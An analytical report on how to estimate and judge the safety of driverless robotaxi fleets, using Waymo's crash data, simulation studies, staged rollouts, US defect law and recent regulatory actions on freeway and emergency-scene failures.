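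Applying the same probability to all 403,581 lane changes would give 31 crashes. The paper gives an 80% confidence interval of about 5% either way, which would change the estimate of 13 by less than one. But the interval covers only the randomness of the simulation, not errors in the model of how people change lanes or the difference between this simple vehicle and a real robotaxi.

O'Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that a simulated crash probability is meaningful only if engineers can estimate how real traffic behaves. Liu and colleagues checked their simulator against crash records from Michigan. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers, and the mix of crash types was similar to that in Ann Arbor. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic overall, but it doesn't test how an automated car would fail in it.

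The estimate also depends on the setup. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same simulator, gives Autoware.Universe 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, compared with about three in Liu and colleagues' test. Its human crash rate is also lower, at 1.86 per million miles, so the software's rate is about 2,000 times the human rate instead of 1,000 times. The software in the *TeraSim* test received perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test can reveal bad decisions but not how often the car would fail to see a chain.

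### Gates and chains from test to forecast

Suppose a company tests new software on recordings of 200 closed gates and chains, each at a different place, and it detects all of them in time. How many collisions should the company expect in a year of 208 million miles?

Assume that a car meets a closed gate or chain in its path once every 2,000 miles, or about once every two weeks for a typical Waymo car. The fleet would then have 104,000 such encounters a year. Also assume that one failure in four ends in a collision, because the car usually turns, stops for something else or detects the barrier late but still in time. By the rule of three, the failure probability could be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%, so

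upper bound on the expected count = 104,000 × 1.5% × ¼ = 390 collisions a year

The lower end is close to zero. A central estimate requires a prior, and the Jeffreys prior gives a median failure probability of one in 880. In the next table, the ranges for the encounter rate and the chance of a collision are guesses. The last column shows how the forecast changes when only one factor varies.

| Factor | Central value | 95% range | Expected collisions a year |
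|---|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 208 million | Known | 30 |
| Miles per encounter | 2,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 15 to 59 |
| Failure probability | 1 in 880 | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 80 | 0.06 to 325 |
| Chance that a failure becomes a collision | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 to 1 in 2 | 15 to 59 |
| All of them together | | | 0.06 to about 410 |

The failure probability causes nearly all of the uncertainty. If the company knew this probability was one in 880, the other two factors would leave a range of 11 to 79 collisions a year. Knowing the other two factors exactly would only narrow the full range to between 0.06 and 325.

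Waymo's record shows that passing all 200 tests is weak evidence of safety. At the rate of 2023 and 2024, its cars would now hit gates and chains about 67 times a year, which corresponds to a failure probability of one in 390 under the assumptions above. Software with that failure probability would have a 60% chance of passing every test.

The company would need about 1,200 clean examples to bring the upper bound down to 67 collisions a year, and 78,000 to bring it down to one. It would have trouble finding 78,000 different gates for a test set, but its fleet would encounter that many in nine months.

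The 200 examples must also be independent and new to the software. If they came from only 40 gates, they could provide little more evidence than 40 independent tests, and the upper bound would be closer to 1,950 collisions a year. If engineers had fixed the software's mistakes on these same recordings until none remained, the absence of errors would be weak evidence of how the software handles other gates.

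For a much rarer hazard, the encounter rate can matter more. The fleet would meet about 21 loose horses a year, so even a failure probability of 1.5% would mean at most one failure every three years. But if nobody knew whether a car meets a horse every million miles or every 100 million, that uncertainty alone would make the forecast vary by a factor of 100.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so researchers have tried to use them to estimate crash rates. A common measure is time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, and is zero when they collide.

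Suppose a fleet records 1,000 encounters with a time to collision below 1 second, 500 below 0.9 seconds, 250 below 0.8 seconds, and so on. If the count keeps halving with each 0.1-second step, about one encounter will reach zero, meaning a collision. A small error in the rate of decline greatly changes this estimate. If each step left 60% of the encounters instead of half, there would be about six collisions, and if it left 40%, there would be about 0.1.

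Extreme value theory provides a standard shape for the tail of such data. With a cutoff of u seconds, a scale σ and a shape ξ, both fitted to the near misses,

chance that a near miss becomes a collision = (1 + ξ × u ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

When ξ is negative, the fitted tail ends at a definite point. If it ends before the time to collision reaches zero, the forecast is no crashes.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested this method at five intersections in Leeds, England. They simulated five hours of traffic at each one and compared the forecasts with three years of police records. A simulator with simple driving rules gave no useful forecast at any of the five intersections. At one of them, it produced a tail that ended 0.4 seconds short of a collision, so it predicted no crashes.

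Forecasts from a simulator trained on human driving were much better. When the researchers fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five forecasts fell within the 95% ranges for the actual crash rates. When they combined the five hours first, only three did. But the ranges were wide. At an intersection with one crash a year, the range was 0.21 to 2.92, so a forecast could be wrong by a factor of two and still fall within it.

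Liu, Prato and Markkula also counted the simulated crashes directly. Three of the five intersections had none. The count at the fourth implied 1,752 crashes a year, equivalent to one crash in five simulated hours, and the count at the fifth implied 47,304 a year. The simulator produced realistic near misses but not realistic crashes, probably because its training data contained hardly any crashes.

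There is less evidence for automated vehicles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme value theory to sensor data from Waymo's cars. The researchers had no crashes to check their estimates against, so they used severe near misses instead. The estimates were mostly higher than the observed numbers, some of which fell outside the model's intervals.

A more basic limit is that the method works only if crashes result from the same process as near misses, taken a little further. That is plausible when two cars compete for a gap in traffic. But a car that fails to detect a chain drives into it without braking, perhaps after thousands of encounters in which it stopped with plenty of room. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a recent study has added near misses with roadside infrastructure to this kind of model. That may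 help with poles that a car passes too closely, but not with objects it fails to detect.

### Staged rollout

A company can instead measure the failure probability on the road by releasing new software to a small part of the fleet first. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Waymo treats its safety criteria as predicted values until deployment. The rollout then tests those predictions, provided the company decides in advance what result would stop it.

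The next table continues the example of gates and chains. In the first stage, 5% of the fleet uses the new software for four weeks, and the company stops if it finds two or more failures. In the second, 25% of the fleet uses it for four weeks, and the company stops if it finds six or more.

| True failure probability | Chance of stopping in stage 1 (400 encounters) | Chance of stopping in stage 2 (2,000 encounters) |
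|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 2% |
| 1 in 400 | 26% | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | 99.7% | Almost certain |

The first stage would almost certainly catch very bad software, but would result in about two collisions on average. If the company released that software to every car at once, it would expect ten collisions a week. Software with a failure probability of one in 400, close to the rate implied by Waymo's record, would have a 45% chance of passing both stages.

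These rules count failures rather than collisions, which gives the company four times as many events. But somebody has to find the failures that caused no damage, for example by reviewing recordings from every place where the map shows a gate. The company also has to keep to its rule, because the percentages in the table would no longer apply if it extended a stage whenever the result looked bad and stopped as soon as it looked good.

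Each stage also has to resemble the next for its results to carry over. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that, in the early years of robotaxis, automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as human Uber drivers. Driverless cars from the robotaxi company Cruise crashed significantly more often, while Waymo's crashed less often. The paper used less than a million driverless miles from Cruise, but the comparison shows why a company cannot assume that its crash rate will stay the same when it removes the safety driver.

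### Counting encounters in service

A fleet can measure within days how often it meets a common hazard. If its cars met 2,000 gates and chains a week, one week of data would give the encounter rate to within about 4%, assuming independent encounters. The company could then update its forecast when it entered a new city or the season changed, without waiting for a collision.

For many hazards, nobody has the necessary statistics. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that engineers would first have to choose units, limits and a reliable way of measuring each condition. For a flooded road, they would have to decide how deep the water must be to count and how a passing car could measure the depth. Weather records and maintenance reports might help, but they were collected for other purposes.

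A car normally logs only what it detects. If it missed one chain in 100 without hitting it, its log would show 99 encounters and no failures. The encounter rate would be only 1% too low, but the failure probability would appear to be zero. To find missed hazards, the company could have people watch video from a random sample of its miles, or compare the log with a map of known gates. A random sample is enough for common hazards, but people would have to watch far too much video to check for a horse that a car meets once in 10 million miles.

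### Forecasts and later incidents

The best test of the whole chain would be to publish a forecast before a release and compare it with the incidents that followed. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo could make this comparison internally, by predicting a crash rate in simulation before releasing the software and later confirming it with crash data from the road. Their paper, however, compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, not with an earlier forecast.

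No published study appears to make this comparison for a driverless fleet. The Leeds study comes closest, but it concerns human drivers and crashes that had already happened. Good results there don't show that the same methods would have predicted Waymo's gate collisions or its cars' failures to stop for school buses.

Comparing forecast collisions with actual ones would be more useful if the company published each factor in its forecast separately. Suppose it forecast 30 gate collisions in a year and had 67. If its cars met twice as many gates as expected, the test set may have measured the software correctly, and the company would need to improve its estimate of the encounter rate. If they met the expected number of gates, the company would need to find out whether the software failed more often than in the test or whether more of its failures ended in collisions.

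## Whether to judge a fleet by its rate or by its repeated failures

A fleet can hit twice as many gates as its operator forecast and still injure far fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance. Someone who judges the fleet by its crash rate would want more of its cars on the road, while someone who looks at the repeated gate collisions would see a known fault that the company has not fixed.

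Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), favors the rate. According to Smart Cities Dive, he wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objects that people have expected automated vehicles "to be flawless" while accepting human drivers' record.

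### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The table gives the approximate counts behind these percentages. Its ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rates.

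| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo takes the human rates from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where its cars drive. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It relies on the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so the count of three could rise.

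Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of 48%. A fleet could do worse than people at one type of crash and still have far fewer crashes overall.

### The insurance institute's study

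The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, and cases in which a person was driving or no crash had occurred, which left 736 crashes.

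They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo's driverless cars.

| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
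|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% range for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. For injury crashes alone, the reduction is 81%, with a range of 68% to 89%.

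Austin is the exception, but two crashes are too few to support a conclusion. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, and two crashes are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

The choice of human benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's rate includes an estimate of unreported crashes and concentrates on the dense areas where its cars drive, whereas the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in the city, while the IIHS rates give a reduction of 76%, based on only five Waymo crashes. Waymo has a lower crash rate under both methods, but the size of the difference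 within one city depends partly on which streets are treated as comparable.

The researchers are independent of Waymo, but they relied on the mileage it published and the crash reports it filed. They could not calculate a rate for any other company because no other company publishes the necessary mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the current data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

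Empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people were at risk. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, though empty cars could still have a smaller effect.

Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo agrees that the comparison cannot settle whether its cars are safe enough. It says it decides this before each release using a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

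### Deaths and failures without a crash

None of the crashes in the IIHS study was fatal, but this is weak evidence about the fleet's rate of fatal crashes. Human drivers in the four cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet would have a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. But the number of deaths would already be informative. At the human rate in the IIHS study, which is a rough benchmark, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If all three of Waymo's most serious crashes were fatal, human drivers would have a 15% chance of having three or fewer, so the difference could easily be luck. If none were fatal, human drivers would have about a 1 in 400 chance of matching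 that record.

Neither comparison is much help in assessing Waymo's recent recalls. Both leave out freeways, so they miss cars entering closed freeway lanes. They also count passing a stopped school bus only if the car hits something. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its own car, such as when another driver swerves around a robotaxi and hits a third vehicle. It does this to match police data, which list only the vehicles that made contact.

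The comparison can leave out even collisions. Teoh and colleagues did not count a parking gate arm striking a car as a crash, and they excluded parking garages and driveways. Only one of their 64 Waymo crashes was with a fixed object, although Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with gates and chains over roughly the same miles. Excluding minor contacts is reasonable in a comparison with police reports, but it means that gate and chain collisions could have doubled without changing the result.

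### The case against repeated failures

Philip Koopman, who described the heavy-tail problem, also objects to Waymo's record of fixes. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* responded to the summer recall over freeway construction zones. A widely shared video had shown one car on a closed roadway, but Koopman found "a more concerning pattern" in the recall report, which listed events on several dates. He noted that Waymo had apparently taken no immediate action after the first event. Further incursions that fall, after another fix, strengthened his criticism.

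According to Potter, Waymo told reporters that the November incursion on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The word "isolated" is hard to reconcile with 24 freeway events in two recall filings.

The lack of collisions is a better argument, but 11 incursions in the fall are too few to show that incursions are harmless. Even if each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 11 did. At the fall's pace of about 100 incursions a year, that would mean 24 collisions a year. The true number is probably much lower, but it could be well above zero.

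A fleet can also have a good average safety record while shifting risk from some people to others. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists, so the benefits are not limited to passengers. But Waymo has no separate figure for road workers, or for patients whose ambulance arrives late. Their risk could rise while everyone else's falls, and unlike passengers, they did not choose to use the service.

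The operator's knowledge also matters. Thousands of drivers who each enter a closed lane once are making separate mistakes, but a company whose cars have entered closed lanes ten times knows that an eleventh entry is likely and decides whether to keep its cars driving there.

Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers is still useful for a particular failure. When six vehicles passed the same stopped school bus in Austin in January, five had human drivers. If people pass stopped school buses as often per encounter as Waymo's cars do, the cars have not made children less safe. Showing that would require counts of each group's violations and of the stopped buses it encountered.

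### How US law counts failures

American courts do not require a high failure rate to find a defect. The leading case began in the late 1960s with broken wheels on General Motors vehicles. GM admitted that the number of failures was "significant" but blamed the owners, according to the trial court's ruling in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*. The D.C. Circuit's decision on appeal, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), set the test that later courts used.

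In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated the test. The government has to show that a significant number of vehicles failed because of the defect. "Significant" means only more than negligible, and the number need not be "a substantial percentage of the total". If the government shows this, the court presumes that the whole class of vehicles has the defect, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise.

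The test, as the court restates it, does not depend on whether the vehicle is safer than others overall. A car with the best crash record in the country would still have a defect if its wheels kept breaking. By the same reasoning, Waymo's 16 gate collisions could count as a significant number even though its injury rate was low.

A count of failures isn't always enough to win a defect case. The government lost a 1987 trial over the brakes on GM's 1980 X-cars. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the government had not shown a defect across the whole class. A class-wide defect should be easier to show for a robotaxi fleet in which every car runs the same software.

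The defect must also relate to motor vehicle safety, so a software fault that makes a car choose slow routes could recur every day without requiring a recall. The parties disputed this requirement in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a 1977 D.C. Circuit case in which the majority concluded that the government should have won without a trial.

NHTSA may not need a count of failures to find a defect in software. In an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2016) stated that once engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists whether or not any vehicle has failed. This fits Waymo's pole recall, which followed a single collision whose cause Waymo had identified.

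The bulletin gives only the agency's "current views" on enforcement. According to its final page, which appears in NHTSA's *Reports, Forms, and Record Keeping Requirements* (2016), manufacturers have a continuing duty to look for safety problems and reduce the risk.

### NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes

NHTSA took a similar approach in July 2026, when its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles. NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of these vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

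Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". He asked developers to make the problem a priority, promised meetings by the end of the month, and warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against companies that did not address significant safety concerns. NHTSA said in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had also begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

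The letter does not give the number of incidents, the companies involved or the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. If emergency scenes are common, the vehicles may handle nearly all of them correctly. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and fails at ten emergency scenes in 13 weeks. It fails at about one scene in 1,000 if it meets one every 5,000 miles, but at about one in ten if it meets one every 500,000 miles.

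But developers should have expected and tested common situations, and the harm may never appear in crash data. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes, for example, the patient may die even though the car hit nothing.

### California's freeway order

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went further and restricted Waymo's permit. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering active construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

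The DMV relied on repeated events, people in the path of the cars, and earlier failed corrections, none of which requires a collision. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed can kill a worker, so waiting for an injury to prove the danger would mean testing the software on the workers.

In the statement, Groveman did not compare Waymo with human drivers, who also enter closed lanes, or say how many miles Waymo's cars had driven on freeways. The DMV may therefore have restricted cars that are safer on freeways than the people who replaced them. But Waymo could not show this with its published crash record, which covers only surface streets.

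The order was also narrow, leaving Waymo free to carry passengers on city streets, where its evidence is strongest, and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. An acceptable overall crash rate would not meet that condition.

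### Where the arguments conflict

The argument for judging a fleet by its rate has three premises:

1. What matters is how many people are hurt, and how badly.
2. The fleet hurts fewer people per mile than human drivers would on the same roads.
3. If the fleet drove less, people would drive most of those miles instead.

It follows that restricting the fleet would hurt more people.

The argument for acting on repeated failures also has three:

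1. The fleet keeps making the same mistake, and the operator knows it.
2. The mistake could seriously hurt someone, even if it has not yet.
3. The operator can prevent it at a reasonable cost.

It follows that the operator should prevent it, however good the fleet's average is.

Someone could accept all six premises, because a fleet can be worth keeping on the road and still have a fault that its operator must fix. In most of Waymo's recalls, the cars stayed in service while engineers updated them.

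Some of the premises are doubtful in particular cases. Robotaxis drive many empty miles that replace nobody's driving, but Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they could drive five miles for every human mile they replaced and still reduce injuries. It's harder to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers on the same roads when those roads are freeways, or when the harm is an ambulance arriving late.

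The two arguments conflict when the only way to prevent the mistake is to give up many miles that the cars would drive more safely than people do. Prevention then leads to other injuries, and whether it is reasonable depends on how one weighs them. Someone who counts every injury equally would keep the cars running, while someone who thinks a company has a special duty not to cause harm it can foresee might stop them, even if more people were then hurt in ordinary crashes.

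### One fleet with one new kind of crash

Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has 200 injury crashes, where human drivers would have 400. About once a month, one of its cars enters a closed freeway lane and injures a road worker, which human drivers in this example never do.

Those 12 crashes are 6% of the fleet's total, and without them the reduction would improve from 50% to 53%. They are within the normal variation for a yearly total near 200. An analyst who watched only the total would need about five years to be reasonably sure that something was wrong, even if they knew exactly how many crashes to expect without the problem. An engineer who read the crash reports would probably notice the problem by the second or third month.

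Suppose that 20 million of the miles are on freeways, where human drivers would have 10 injury crashes a year and the fleet has 17, including the 12 with road workers. The table shows what would happen over a year if people drove any miles the fleet gave up and engineers needed two months for a complete fix.

| Response | Injury crashes in a year | Crashes with road workers |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 12 |
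| Withdraw the whole fleet for the year | 400 | 0 |
| Keep the fleet off freeways for the year | 193 | 0 |
| Keep driving everywhere and fix the software | 190 | 2 |
| Keep the fleet off freeways until the fix is ready | 189 | 0 |

In this case, a temporary restriction on freeway driving prevents injuries whether the fleet is judged by its rate or by its repeated failure. The fleet's overall record is a good reason to keep it on city streets, but it does worse than human drivers on freeways, which the overall average doesn't show. California ordered roughly this restriction, although nobody has published the freeway crash rates that would show whether Waymo's case is similar.

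The conflict returns if the fleet injures workers on ordinary city streets and the company cannot predict where the workers will be. The company must then either leave all its cars in service for the two months or withdraw them all. Withdrawing them would prevent injuries to two workers but cause about 35 other injury crashes. On these numbers, the case for leaving the cars in service is strong.

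However, if regulators always excused a known fault because the fleet's average was good, the company would have little reason to hurry. Each month of delay would mean one more injured worker. A regulator could let the cars keep driving but set a deadline for the fix, and start limiting the fleet's growth if the company missed it.
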